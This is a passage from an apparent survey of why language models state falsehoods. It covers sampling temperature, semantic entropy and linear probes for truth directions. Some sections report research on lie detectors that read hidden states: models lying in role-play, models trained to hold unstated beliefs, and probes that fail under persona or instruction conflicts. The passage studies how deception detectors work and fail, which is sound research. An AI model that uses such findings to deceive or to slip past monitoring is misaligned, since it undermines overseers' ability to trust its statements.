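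In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) tested whether truncation improves accuracy in 13 open models with 1.7 to 12 billion weights. The models answered grade-school mathematics problems and MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question. Most deployed systems have a default temperature between 0.6 and 1.0. When La Rosa raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 without truncation, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, while the other seven lost at most 10.

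The six models lost accuracy at the higher temperature because many more of their responses reached the length limit or ended without an answer, not because they gave more wrong answers. In a sample of Llama 3.1 8B responses that reached the limit at a temperature of 1.3, all were incoherent. So this loss of accuracy is little evidence on whether a higher temperature makes a model state falsehoods.

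Truncation recovered most of the lost accuracy. For each of the four affected models that La Rosa tested with truncation, the best method brought accuracy back to within six points of its level at temperature 0.7. For models that had kept their accuracy, no method clearly helped at 0.7 or 1.0. The largest gain was 3.3 points, but with only 50 questions per test, La Rosa could not rule out a gain of up to 9 points.

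### How one token can settle an answer

A model predicts each token from the text so far, including any token the program drew by chance. The program doesn't go back and change earlier tokens, so one unlucky draw can affect everything that follows.

*Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B works through a word problem about sports equipment. After the words "So the cleats cost", the most probable next token, 20, led to the correct total of 115. When the program took 30 instead, the model continued from that wrong price with "30 - 20 = 10" and reached a total of 105.

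Troshin and colleagues measured the danger of sampling a token by comparing the expected accuracy of an answer finished with greedy decoding to that of one where a single token is sampled before greedy decoding resumes. The difference is the sampling risk at that position. If half of the probability there is on tokens that lead to a wrong total, and greedy decoding gives the right one, the risk is 0.5. In 100 correct solutions, they found that some numbers carried a high risk, particularly where the model's probabilities were spread out. They then trained a classifier to switch to greedy decoding at risky positions. At high temperatures, this gave more accurate answers than min-p alone for the same amount of variety.

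Greedy decoding can also commit the model to a wrong answer, because it picks the most probable token rather than the most probable answer. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, describe a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave probabilities of 0.24 to "Saint", 0.13 to "C" and 0.12 to "St", all of which can begin one of the cathedral's names, and 0.31 to "Mos", which begins a wrong answer. Greedy decoding therefore chose "Mos", whereas sampling at temperature 1 would have started correctly about half the time.

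To find out how common this is, Yeom and colleagues examined the wrong answers of nine post-trained models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. In 3–10% of the wrong answers, tokens that fitted the right answer had at least 20% of the probability, but greedy decoding started with a different token. In another 12–37%, the first token fitted but the rest of the answer didn't, as when a model answered "Adam Levine" instead of "Adam Smith". Yeom and colleagues treat both groups as cases where the right answer was available to the model. This is doubtful for the second group, because many names begin with "Adam", so a high probability for that token doesn't show that the model was close to answering "Adam Smith".

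A language model that gives a wrong answer can go on to make further false statements to justify it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that they often answered wrongly, and the models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. When asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models had apparently made the claims they later recognised as false because those claims fitted an answer they had already given.

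### Answering from memory

Temperature should matter most for facts that a model has only partly learned, because the model spreads its probability over several answers. La Rosa reports that an early study, Renze and Guven (2024), found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had no effect on performance on multiple-choice problems. But a model answering a multiple-choice problem has few possible answers to choose from, and many of those problems test reasoning more than memory.

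In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested recall of obscure facts in August 2026. They wrote 1,094 questions on which reliable sources disagree, such as Mother Teresa's date of birth, which is given as both 26 and 27 August 1910. A model had to give every account it could recall without looking anything up. Recall was complete if the model gave all the verified answers and nothing wrong, and partial if it gave only some of them. Any other response counted as a failure.

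For four models, they compared temperatures of 0 and 1 and kept all other settings the same.

| Model | Complete, T = 0 | Complete, T = 1 | Failed, T = 0 | Failed, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.8% | 16.0% | 26.7% | 27.8% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.9% | 20.7% | 22.7% | 23.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.5% | 22.7% | 23.0% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 11.3% | 11.8% | 30.4% | 29.5% |

Complete recall changed by less than half a percentage point in every model, and Pan and colleagues found no statistically significant difference. Partial and failed recall changed slightly more, by up to about 1.6 points.

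These totals don't show that each answer stayed the same. If a higher temperature turned 50 right answers wrong and 50 wrong answers right, the total wouldn't change. The worked cases above suggest why this might happen, since sampling can replace a correct most likely answer with a wrong one, or a wrong one with a less likely answer that is correct. Temperature also makes no difference on average when the model gives every answer the same probability, and very little when one answer has almost all the probability.

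Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, found a much larger effect, but over a wider range of temperatures and with a selected set of questions. For each of five models, they collected 1,000 questions from each of three question sets, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly at temperature zero. They then asked each question ten times at every temperature from 0.2 to 2.0, in steps of 0.2. A fact's "breaking temperature" is the lowest at which fewer than half of the ten answers are right.

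Accuracy fell as the temperature rose for every model and question set, and the smaller Llama models sometimes lost more than 60% of their accuracy. However, the experiment used only facts that the models initially got right, so accuracy could only fall. It left out the misconceptions in the second row of the table above, where a higher temperature helps.

The temperature at which a correct answer's probability falls below one half depends on how the model distributes the rest of the probability. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.8 at temperature 1. If a single wrong answer has the other 0.2, the correct answer stays above one half at every temperature. If the 0.2 is divided equally among 20 wrong answers, the correct answer falls below one half at a temperature of about 1.46. A moderate increase in temperature can therefore make the model wrong more often than right, even about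 a fact it is quite confident of at temperature 1.

Fastowski and colleagues found only a weak to moderate correlation between the entropy of an answer's tokens and its breaking temperature, averaging −0.48 for most models and −0.24 for GPT-4o-mini. One reason may be that they calculated entropy from only the ten most probable tokens, which leaves out much of the tail that high temperatures make more likely. Numeric answers were the most stable and names of people the least. Fastowski and colleagues suggest this is because names usually take more tokens, which creates more chances for an error.

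### Answering from a supplied document

When the prompt includes a document that contains the answer, a model doesn't need to have learned the answer in training. It has to find the relevant passage and avoid adding anything the document doesn't support. A model could be good at this and poor at recalling facts, or the reverse.

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (March 2026), Roig, of the company Kamiwaza AI, studied this kind of question with 35 open models. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known in advance and no model could have memorised them. The prompts contained about 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Some questions asked about people or things that appeared nowhere in the documents, so any specific answer was a fabrication. Each model answered at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, with eight runs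 at each.

Temperature zero gave the highest overall accuracy in 54 of 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware (60%), but the lowest fabrication rate in only 42 (47%). Roig concludes that temperature zero can increase hallucination for a majority of models. The comparison doesn't support this, because it sets temperature zero against the best of three higher temperatures. If temperature made no difference, one of those three would have the lowest rate in about 75% of combinations, but one of them did in only 53%.

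Temperature affected accuracy far less than the choice of model did. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperatures was about 2 percentage points, while the gap between the best and worst models was more than 70. A model that was good at finding facts could still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B answered 90% of questions about a single document correctly, but it fabricated answers to about half of the questions about missing information, even at its best temperature for each task.

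Temperature zero had a clearer disadvantage with long documents, where it made some models repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. At 128,000 tokens, this happened in 14% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses at temperature zero and 2% at temperature 1. According to Roig, once a repeated phrase becomes the most probable continuation, greedy decoding keeps choosing it, whereas a random draw can select something else. La Rosa also found runaway responses at high temperatures, because the program drew too many improbable tokens.

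A smaller experiment also found that temperature had little effect on most models. Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, gave four older models medical questions with the relevant text and scored how well their responses matched the reference answer and the text. Most scores barely changed between temperatures of 0 and 1, but the score of Falcon-7B, the weakest model overall, fell from 0.60 to 0.47.

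Temperature can change accuracy on particular kinds of question even when average accuracy barely moves. *ClosureBench* (2026) tests whether models reason correctly about when to treat missing information as false. For instance, a list of the passengers on a flight normally implies that nobody else was on board, but a list of some famous passengers doesn't. For four models, overall accuracy at temperature 1 was within one percentage point of accuracy at temperature 0. But on a narrower measure of cases where this assumption changes, DeepSeek Pro lost 16 points and DeepSeek Flash lost almost 10.

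### Asking the same question several times

A program can also draw several complete answers and compare them. The simplest method is majority voting, which returns the most common answer. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.8 and a single wrong answer 0.2. At temperature 1, the result is right 80% of the time with one draw, 90% with a vote among three and 99% with a vote among eleven. Voting makes the result worse if a misconception has a probability of 0.6 and the true answer 0.4. The result is then right 40% of the time with one draw, 35% with three and 25% with eleven.

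Like greedy decoding, voting favours the model's most probable answer, but it counts whole answers instead of tokens. In the Saint Basil's example, a vote could combine answers that start with "Saint", "St" and "C". Voting can also help when different lines of reasoning lead to the same result, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on grade-school mathematics.

If a program can check the answers, for example by verifying a proof or running code, only one draw needs to be correct. With the misconception above, ten draws at temperature zero would all be wrong, but ten at temperature 1 would include the truth 99% of the time. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that the best temperature in this case depends on the number of draws, and that mixing temperatures improves results only modestly over a single well-chosen one. A program can't check a fact such as a stranger's birthday without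 a source.

Variation between answers can also reveal that a model is guessing. DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different dates for the same birthday, so at least two were wrong. At temperature zero, the model would probably have given the same wrong date each time.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measurement. Their method draws ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' calibration tests. A language model puts two answers together if each implies the other. If p(C) is the share of the probability in group C, the semantic entropy is

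SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

When the answers count equally, ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split between two meanings gives 0.61, and ten answers with different meanings give 2.30. A high value suggests that the model is guessing.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy was higher for a wrong answer than for a right one 79% of the time, where chance would be 50%. The figure was 69% for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 70% for asking the model whether its answer was true. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They say it doesn't detect errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

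Later tests suggest that such errors are common. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some sets of questions, almost half of the answers that a model gave with the same meaning every time were wrong. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested the method on seven sets of questions. Depending on the set, all the sampled answers fell into one group on 39% to 99% of the questions that models got wrong. Semantic entropy is then zero, as it would be if the model were certain and right. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones only 48–62% of the time.

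Part of this failure may come from how the answers were grouped. Pawar and colleagues compared answers by the similarity of their numerical representations, without checking whether each implied the other. The 99% comes from financial summaries with similar names and figures, where two answers with different amounts could have similar representations and be grouped together. Variation can also suggest an error where there is none. A model asked how many people sit on a criminal jury may answer 6 or 12, and both can be correct because the number depends on the jurisdiction.

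Temperature also affects which errors semantic entropy can detect. In experiments with Mistral models, *HACK* (2025) found that more errors had low semantic entropy at a temperature of 0.5 than at 1. This is expected, because lowering the temperature concentrates the samples on the most likely answer. At a temperature of zero, every sample is the same, so semantic entropy can't distinguish a guess from a well-known fact.

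Popular misconceptions are particularly hard because a model may give the same false answer at any ordinary temperature. On TruthfulQA, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy ranked wrong answers above right ones only 58% of the time, while probes of the model's hidden states did so 77–92% of the time.

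## Whether hidden states separate true from false statements

A model that gives the same false answer every time may still process that answer differently from a true one. Repeated sampling can't reveal this difference because it uses only the answers, but a probe of the model's hidden states might. Ravfogel and colleagues showed that next-token training can produce a truth direction, which separates true from false statements, in a small network's hidden states, because judging whether one statement is true helps to predict the next. Researchers who have looked for truth directions in large language models disagree about what they found.

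### How to build a probe

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, built an early probe for truth. They collected 6,084 short statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and general science. For most topics, they took a fact from a table, such as hydrogen's atomic number being 1, and made a false version by copying a value from another row ("The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34"). They gave each statement to a language model and recorded one layer's hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers.

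The probe is a separate, much smaller program that takes these numbers and outputs the probability that the statement is true. Training adjusts the probe and leaves the language model unchanged. Azaria and Mitchell used a small neural network, but most later studies use a linear probe, which computes

P(true) = σ(θ·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, θ is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The probe labels a statement true if its hidden state lies far enough along the direction defined by θ.

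A probe could score well by learning quirks of one topic, such as which city names tend to appear in the true statements. Azaria and Mitchell therefore trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. At the best of the five layers they tried, accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. Guessing would score 50%. When they asked OPT-6.7B to judge the statements, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, it was right only 54% of the time. A classifier of the same design that used BERT's numerical representations of the sentences also scored 54%, so the wording alone doesn't seem to be enough to separate true statements from false ones.

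The probe's truth estimates also differed from the probability that the model assigned to each sentence. OPT-6.7B assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", probably because people often write the first sentence. The probe estimated a 3% chance that the first sentence was true and a 62% chance that the second was.

Accuracy was lower on 245 sentences that OPT-6.7B had written. Accuracy at the best layer was 64%, or 71% after Azaria and Mitchell used some of the sentences to choose a better cut-off. GPT-4 scored 84% from the text of the same sentences alone. Some sentences were not clearly true or false, such as one giving Lima an average of one hour of sunshine a day, which is true in winter.

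### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained with Azaria and Mitchell's method on ordinary statements failed on statements containing the word "not". They concluded that the probes had learned something that correlates with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere.

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead detect whether two things are associated. "Paris" and "France" are associated in both the true statement "Paris is in France" and the false statement "Paris is not in France", so this probe will do well on affirmative statements but not on negated ones.

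Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, trained linear probes on statements together with their opposites, so that the probes could not rely on association instead of truth. They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and tested three sizes of Llama 2. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" labelled Spanish translations with over 95% accuracy. The two kinds of statement have little in common apart from being true or false, so a quirk of either subject would not easily explain this result.

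In the 13-billion-weight model, true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", but in the largest model they separated in the same direction for both. Marks and Tegmark suggest that small models represent more superficial properties of a sentence and larger models also represent more general ones.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained the failure on negated statements by fitting two directions at once. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

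h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The other direction, t_P, points from false to true in ordinary statements and from true to false in negated ones.

Suppose the two directions are perpendicular and equally long, so that two coordinates describe each statement's position relative to the average for its topic. A probe trained only on ordinary statements then learns the diagonal direction (1, 1).

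| Statement | Position | Score along (1, 1) | Score along t_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Uno" means "one" (true) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| "Dos" means "enemy" (false) | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| "Dos" does not mean "enemy" (true) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| "Uno" does not mean "one" (false) | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The diagonal separates the first two statements better than t_G does, but it gives both negated statements the same score. The second coordinate is 1 whenever the two words belong together, so in this example t_P behaves like the association described above. If t_P were longer than t_G, the diagonal probe would consistently misclassify negated statements.

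In Llama 3 8B, the direction t_G ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time. Bürger and colleagues used it in a classifier that labelled 94% of statements correctly on topics it hadn't seen, about the same as an ordinary linear probe trained on both kinds of statement. The classifier did only slightly worse on German translations. The researchers also found a similar pair of directions in several other models and in the base version of Llama 3 8B, so next-token training seems to be enough to produce them, without later training on correct or approved answers.

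Bürger and colleagues also tried the classifier on lies that Llama 3 8B told while playing a role. In one scenario, an estate agent is selling a house with termites and a buyer asks about pests. The classifier correctly sorted 94% of the clear lies and clear truthful replies, compared with 79% for the ordinary linear probe. This test used only 104 of the 208 replies, because the researchers set aside the rest as ambiguous or otherwise unsuitable.

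### Finding a direction without labels

Someone using a model to find out whether a disputed claim is true can't label that claim in advance. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. The method relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be correct answers to the same question.

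For each question, they wrote one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recorded the model's hidden state for each. The most obvious difference between the two is the last word. To remove it, they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and did the same for "No". They then trained a linear probe to give probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the two texts are true, by minimising

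[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, two of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45. Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 doesn't change the loss, so the method sorts the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored it using whichever labeling of the groups gave the higher accuracy.

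"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested six older models on ten sets of questions, including whether a review is positive and whether a passage supports an answer. A probe trained without labels averaged 71% accuracy, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for a linear probe trained with labels. These averages leave out one model that had been trained on most of the test sets. In another test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80% to 71%. The accuracy of the probe trained without labels stayed above 80% on UnifiedQA.

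Any property that holds for exactly one text in each pair can minimise the loss, not just truth. For example, if every prompt quoted someone's opinion, a probe that detected which answer agreed with that opinion would have a loss as low as one that detected the truth. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that after the subtraction step removes the most prominent difference between the texts, the method assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. Earlier work had shown that it may not be.

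A probe trained with labels avoids this problem because the labels rule out any property that disagrees with them. But they can rule out a property other than truth only if the training data includes statements for which that property and truth would give different labels, such as the negated statements that separated truth from association.

### Steering along a truth direction

A probe might detect information that the model never uses, just as the nephew in Levinstein and Herrmann's example profits by reversing his uncle's stock tips. To test whether a model uses a hidden state, researchers change that state and observe the output.

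Marks and Tegmark gave Llama 2 13B a prompt with two labelled examples followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They replaced one hidden state at a time with the matching state from the same prompt about Toronto, which is in Canada. Replacing states at the city's name changed the model's verdict, presumably because those states identify the city. Replacing states at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to output its verdict, also changed it, as did replacing states at the statement's last word and full stop. Marks and Tegmark looked for a truth direction in this last group of states.

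They then shifted these states along directions learned from statements about cities, and tested the effect on statements about Spanish words. Let d be the model's probability for "TRUE" minus its probability for "FALSE". For false statements, the effect of the shift is

(d after the shift − d for false statements) / (d for true statements − d for false statements)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed, and an effect of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. In the 13-billion-weight model, the effect was 0.85 for a direction that runs from the average false statement to the average true one. It was 0.33 for the direction that a standard linear probe learned from the same data, although both kinds of probe were about equally accurate at labelling the Spanish statements. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how much the model relies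 on the probe's direction.

One result casts some doubt on the view that these shifts act on truth. Marks and Tegmark also computed a direction from text unrelated to facts, by comparing passages with likely and unlikely last words, and its effect was 0.70. This may be because the true Spanish translations are nearly always the more likely ones, but Marks and Tegmark leave the question open.

Changing a model's verdict of "TRUE" or "FALSE" is also easier than changing what it writes. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tried to change what a model writes on TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions. A transformer's attention has many parallel units, called heads. They trained a separate linear probe on the output of every head in LLaMA-7B, using 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false. Many probes did no better than chance, while the best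 reached 83% accuracy.

They then selected the heads with the most accurate probes and, at every token the model wrote, added this to each head's output:

α·σ·θ

Here θ is the truth direction for that head, σ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along it, and α sets the strength of the push. The method raised Alpaca's score from 32.5% to 65.1%. A stronger push made the answers more truthful but less helpful.

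The directions came from TruthfulQA's own labels, and gains were smaller on three tests with other kinds of questions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from features particular to TruthfulQA, such as how often the right answer contradicts an assumption in the question. Still, shifting hidden states along a fixed direction can't supply the many unrelated facts needed to answer the questions, so Alpaca must already have contained much of the information that its usual answers left out.

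### What else a probe might detect

True sentences are often likelier than false ones, so a probe might detect likelihood rather than truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this by training probes on text that ended in either likely or unlikely words. These probes did worse than chance on sets of statements where likely sentences tend to be false, such as negated statements. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B assigns France the highest probability of any country. Probes trained to detect truth did well on such statements, so they can't have relied only on likelihood.

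Marks and Tegmark couldn't distinguish truth from common belief, because they tested facts that nearly everyone agrees on, such as where Paris is. TruthfulQA is better for telling the two apart, since its false answers are widely believed. A probe that only detected common belief should do badly on it, whereas Li and colleagues' best probe was right 83% of the time. But they trained that probe on TruthfulQA, so it may have learned how the true answers are worded.

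von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined whether probes follow the truth or the beliefs of whatever character the model is playing. They told three models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and an astronomer who thinks the Sun goes around the Earth. They kept questions that all three models answered correctly as ordinary assistants and wrongly in character, which gave them 8,916 responses.

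In these data, a probe could succeed just by detecting the instruction to play a character. Von Klinski and colleagues removed this clue by placing the correct and the incorrect answer after the same instruction. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested then failed to identify the false answer.

They built three more tests to find out why. In each, something that normally accompanies truth accompanies falsehood instead:

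- For likelihood, the prompt contains wrongly answered questions and a scoring rule that rewards false answers, so the model comes to expect another false answer.
- For a character's belief, the prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13, but not that she will say so.
- For obedience, the prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction and the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

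Every earlier probe failed at least one of the tests. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a linear probe on elementary facts, adding examples in which the answer conflicts with an instruction. It passed all three tests and was the best overall at separating true from false answers given in character. So while a model plays a flat-earther, its hidden states still contain information about the answer it would normally give, even though many probes miss it. The new probe's success on the obedience test is less impressive than on the others, because its training data addressed that problem directly.

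In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) found a further weakness in two lie detectors that use hidden states, which did much worse on 13 models trained to hold beliefs they don't state than on ordinary models told to lie. Across 31 ordinary models with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, these two detectors and two other kinds worked better the more capable the model was. Cooney verified the 13 models' unstated beliefs from their written reasoning. A judge that read this reasoning was right 82% of the time, with lies and honest answers weighted equally, but the test favours the judge because Cooney had selected beliefs that show up in written reasoning.

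### Directions that change during a conversation

If a truth direction depends partly on who is speaking, it might change during a conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using Google's Gemma 3 27B. They trained a linear probe on yes-no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. After they told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two wrongly answered questions, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones.

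This probe may have detected which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new one on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so it had to find something that stayed the same in both. They used the new probe to follow two longer conversations, one about whether the model is conscious and another in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

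The new probe still separated true from false answers to unrelated science questions, but on questions about the conversation's topic, it came to rate the false answers as more factual. The model's own answers changed in the same way. It answered 78% of the questions about chakras correctly at the start of the conversation and none after it, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

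Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. When they used a script in which two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, the probe's output switched back and forth with the speaker. The output changed much less after the model had written a clearly fictional story. The steady results on unrelated questions also fit this explanation, because someone who believes in chakras can still know that sound doesn't travel through a vacuum.

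Fixed directions are unreliable for steering as well as for detection. In a separate experiment, Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing hidden states along the same direction sometimes had opposite effects on the answer at different points in a conversation. They studied only a few conversations because each needed its own set of questions. The smallest Gemma 3 model they tested, with 4 billion weights, showed little change.

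Mahadik and Skapars, in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (May 2026), tried to use the speaker's role to build better probes. They had two Llama models, with 3 and 8 billion weights, answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the hidden states for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. They then trained linear probes on each response's coordinates along those three directions instead of on its full hidden state.

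These probes usually transferred better from one set of deceptive responses to another, although some did worse on the set they were trained on. A probe that uses only three coordinates has fewer accidental features to learn. However, the method detects deceptive behaviour rather than falsehood. Mahadik and Skapars's questions concern omissions, and a spin doctor can mislead people with only true statements by leaving things out.

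### What a successful linear probe shows

A direction that separates true from false statements may be a small detail of a model's hidden states or one of the main ways they vary. Probe accuracy can't distinguish these cases, as Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt argued in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (October 2026). They prove that a large enough untrained network with random weights will usually let a linear probe recover many properties of its input.

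Kutluozen and colleagues simulated inputs that each depended on two hidden numbers. A linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly from a random network once it had about 100 units. The researchers then tried to predict the network's features from the two numbers. The numbers explained 99% of the variation in the features of a 1,024-unit network trained to keep the numbers easy to read, but only about 20% in the random network. Six vision models they tested had more of this structure than a random network but much less than the trained one.

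The result for random networks is less damaging to truth probes than it may seem. A random network can pass on an object's position because the picture already contains it, but the words "Hanoi is in Poland" don't contain the fact that Hanoi isn't in Poland. When a probe works on facts from a topic outside its own training data, the information must therefore have come from the language model.

The result matters for claims that truth is one of the main directions in a model. Bürger and colleagues found that their two truth directions accounted for more than 60% of the variation among averaged hidden states after removing differences between topics and variation unrelated to truth. In the original hidden states, the figure was about 10%. A small share isn't surprising, since the network must also represent grammar, subject matter and style.

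Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, add that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the property. Language models represent some properties nonlinearly, such as the days of the week, which they arrange in a circle. So if a linear probe fails to find a representation of truth in a model, the model may still have one.

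Even if hidden states clearly separate true from false statements, the separation may not affect the output. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (Walker, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) points out that later layers can merge states that an earlier layer kept apart. The steering experiments are therefore stronger evidence than any probe's accuracy.

### Answers that a model encodes but does not give

Li and colleagues found that probes on LLaMA-7B were 40 percentage points more accurate on TruthfulQA than the answers the model generated. Part of this gap comes from comparing different tasks. A probe only has to judge an answer that someone else has written, which can be easier than producing a correct one.

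Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared models' outputs and hidden states more fairly by applying the same definition of knowledge to both. They found that models consistently encode more facts than they express, though the size of the gap varies. In the most extreme cases, a model's hidden states identified the correct answer perfectly, but the model was unlikely to write that answer even once in many attempts. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, also report models that encode the right answer while repeatedly giving a wrong one.

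Drawing more samples is an inefficient way to recover such answers. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 10,000, then 1,000 samples have less than a 10% chance of including it. A probe could select the answer from a list of candidates, but only if someone had already included it.

Writing one token at a time can create this kind of gap. In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a model wrote that Tiztoutine, a town in Morocco, is in "the republic of", a common way to begin a country's name. Morocco is a kingdom, so the model could no longer finish the sentence correctly, and it wrote "Niger". A probe classifies the sentence after it is finished, so the earlier choice of words doesn't constrain it.

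Imitation can also produce a gap between a model's hidden states and its outputs. Joshi and colleagues trained small transformers whose hidden states contained the true answer even when the models were imitating an inaccurate writer.

If a model lacks a fact, a probe cannot find the answer in its hidden states, but those states may still indicate that the fact is missing. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) describes directions in the hidden states that indicate whether a model recognises the person or thing in a question. Pushing the hidden states along these directions could make a model decline questions about familiar names or invent details about unfamiliar ones. *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?* (Duan, Yang and Tam, 2024) also reports that hidden states in LLaMA models differ between genuine and made-up answers.

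A model would need these signals to abstain at the right times, a possibility the theorems about hallucination leave open. But a model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. It may have read hundreds of articles about a politician, none of which gives a birthday, and its strong familiarity with the name could then encourage a wrong answer.

### What would count as representing truth

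Levinstein and Herrmann's three conditions were that an internal pattern carries information about truth, that the model uses this pattern, and that the pattern can be wrong. Probes that work on new topics and on negated statements partly meet the first condition. To meet it fully, a single probe would have to keep working throughout a long conversation, and when the true answer is unlikely, goes against instructions, or contradicts what the speaker believes.

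The second condition is that changing the hidden state should affect more than whether the model labels one sentence true. If a researcher shifts the state for "Chicago is in Canada" towards true, a model that uses this state as a record of the facts should also give prices in Canadian dollars when planning a trip to Chicago. Slocum and colleagues looked for this kind of consistency after training a false baking temperature into Llama. The experiments with Spanish words tested only the model's label for each statement.

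The third condition means that a model can represent truth and still get the facts wrong. If a model has learned a falsehood from its training text, a probe for what the model represents as true should classify that falsehood as true.

Finally, researchers would need a way to distinguish truth from what reliable sources say. Azaria and Mitchell took their labels mostly from reference tables, and TruthfulQA's reference answers come from trusted websites, so a probe that detected agreement with such sources would get the same score as one that detected truth. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test the probe on claims that the standard sources had wrong when the model was trained and that later evidence corrected.

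## Whether models represent the state of the world

Researchers call a language model's internal representation of a situation a world model. It might track who is in the library in a detective story or where the pieces are in a board game, whereas a truth direction sorts statements one at a time. World models are hard to study with ordinary text because nobody can write down the complete state of the world behind a web page. Most experiments therefore use games, street maps and simulated planets, where researchers know the true state at every step.

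### What counts as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose experimentally testable criteria for whether a network contains a world model. A simple function, such as a linear probe, must be able to recover a simplified description of the world from the network's hidden states. The same kind of function must not be able to recover that description directly from the input, because the network must have had to work it out. The description also must not be readable from the output. For example, a network trained to report whether a review is favourable will represent that because it is the task, so this representation doesn't count. Finally, the representation must be causal, meaning that changing it changes the output in the way the description predicts.

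In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. The activity of a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers held that unit at a low value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at a high value, it wrote positive ones. The network had a causal model of a very small part of the world, the reviewer's mood.

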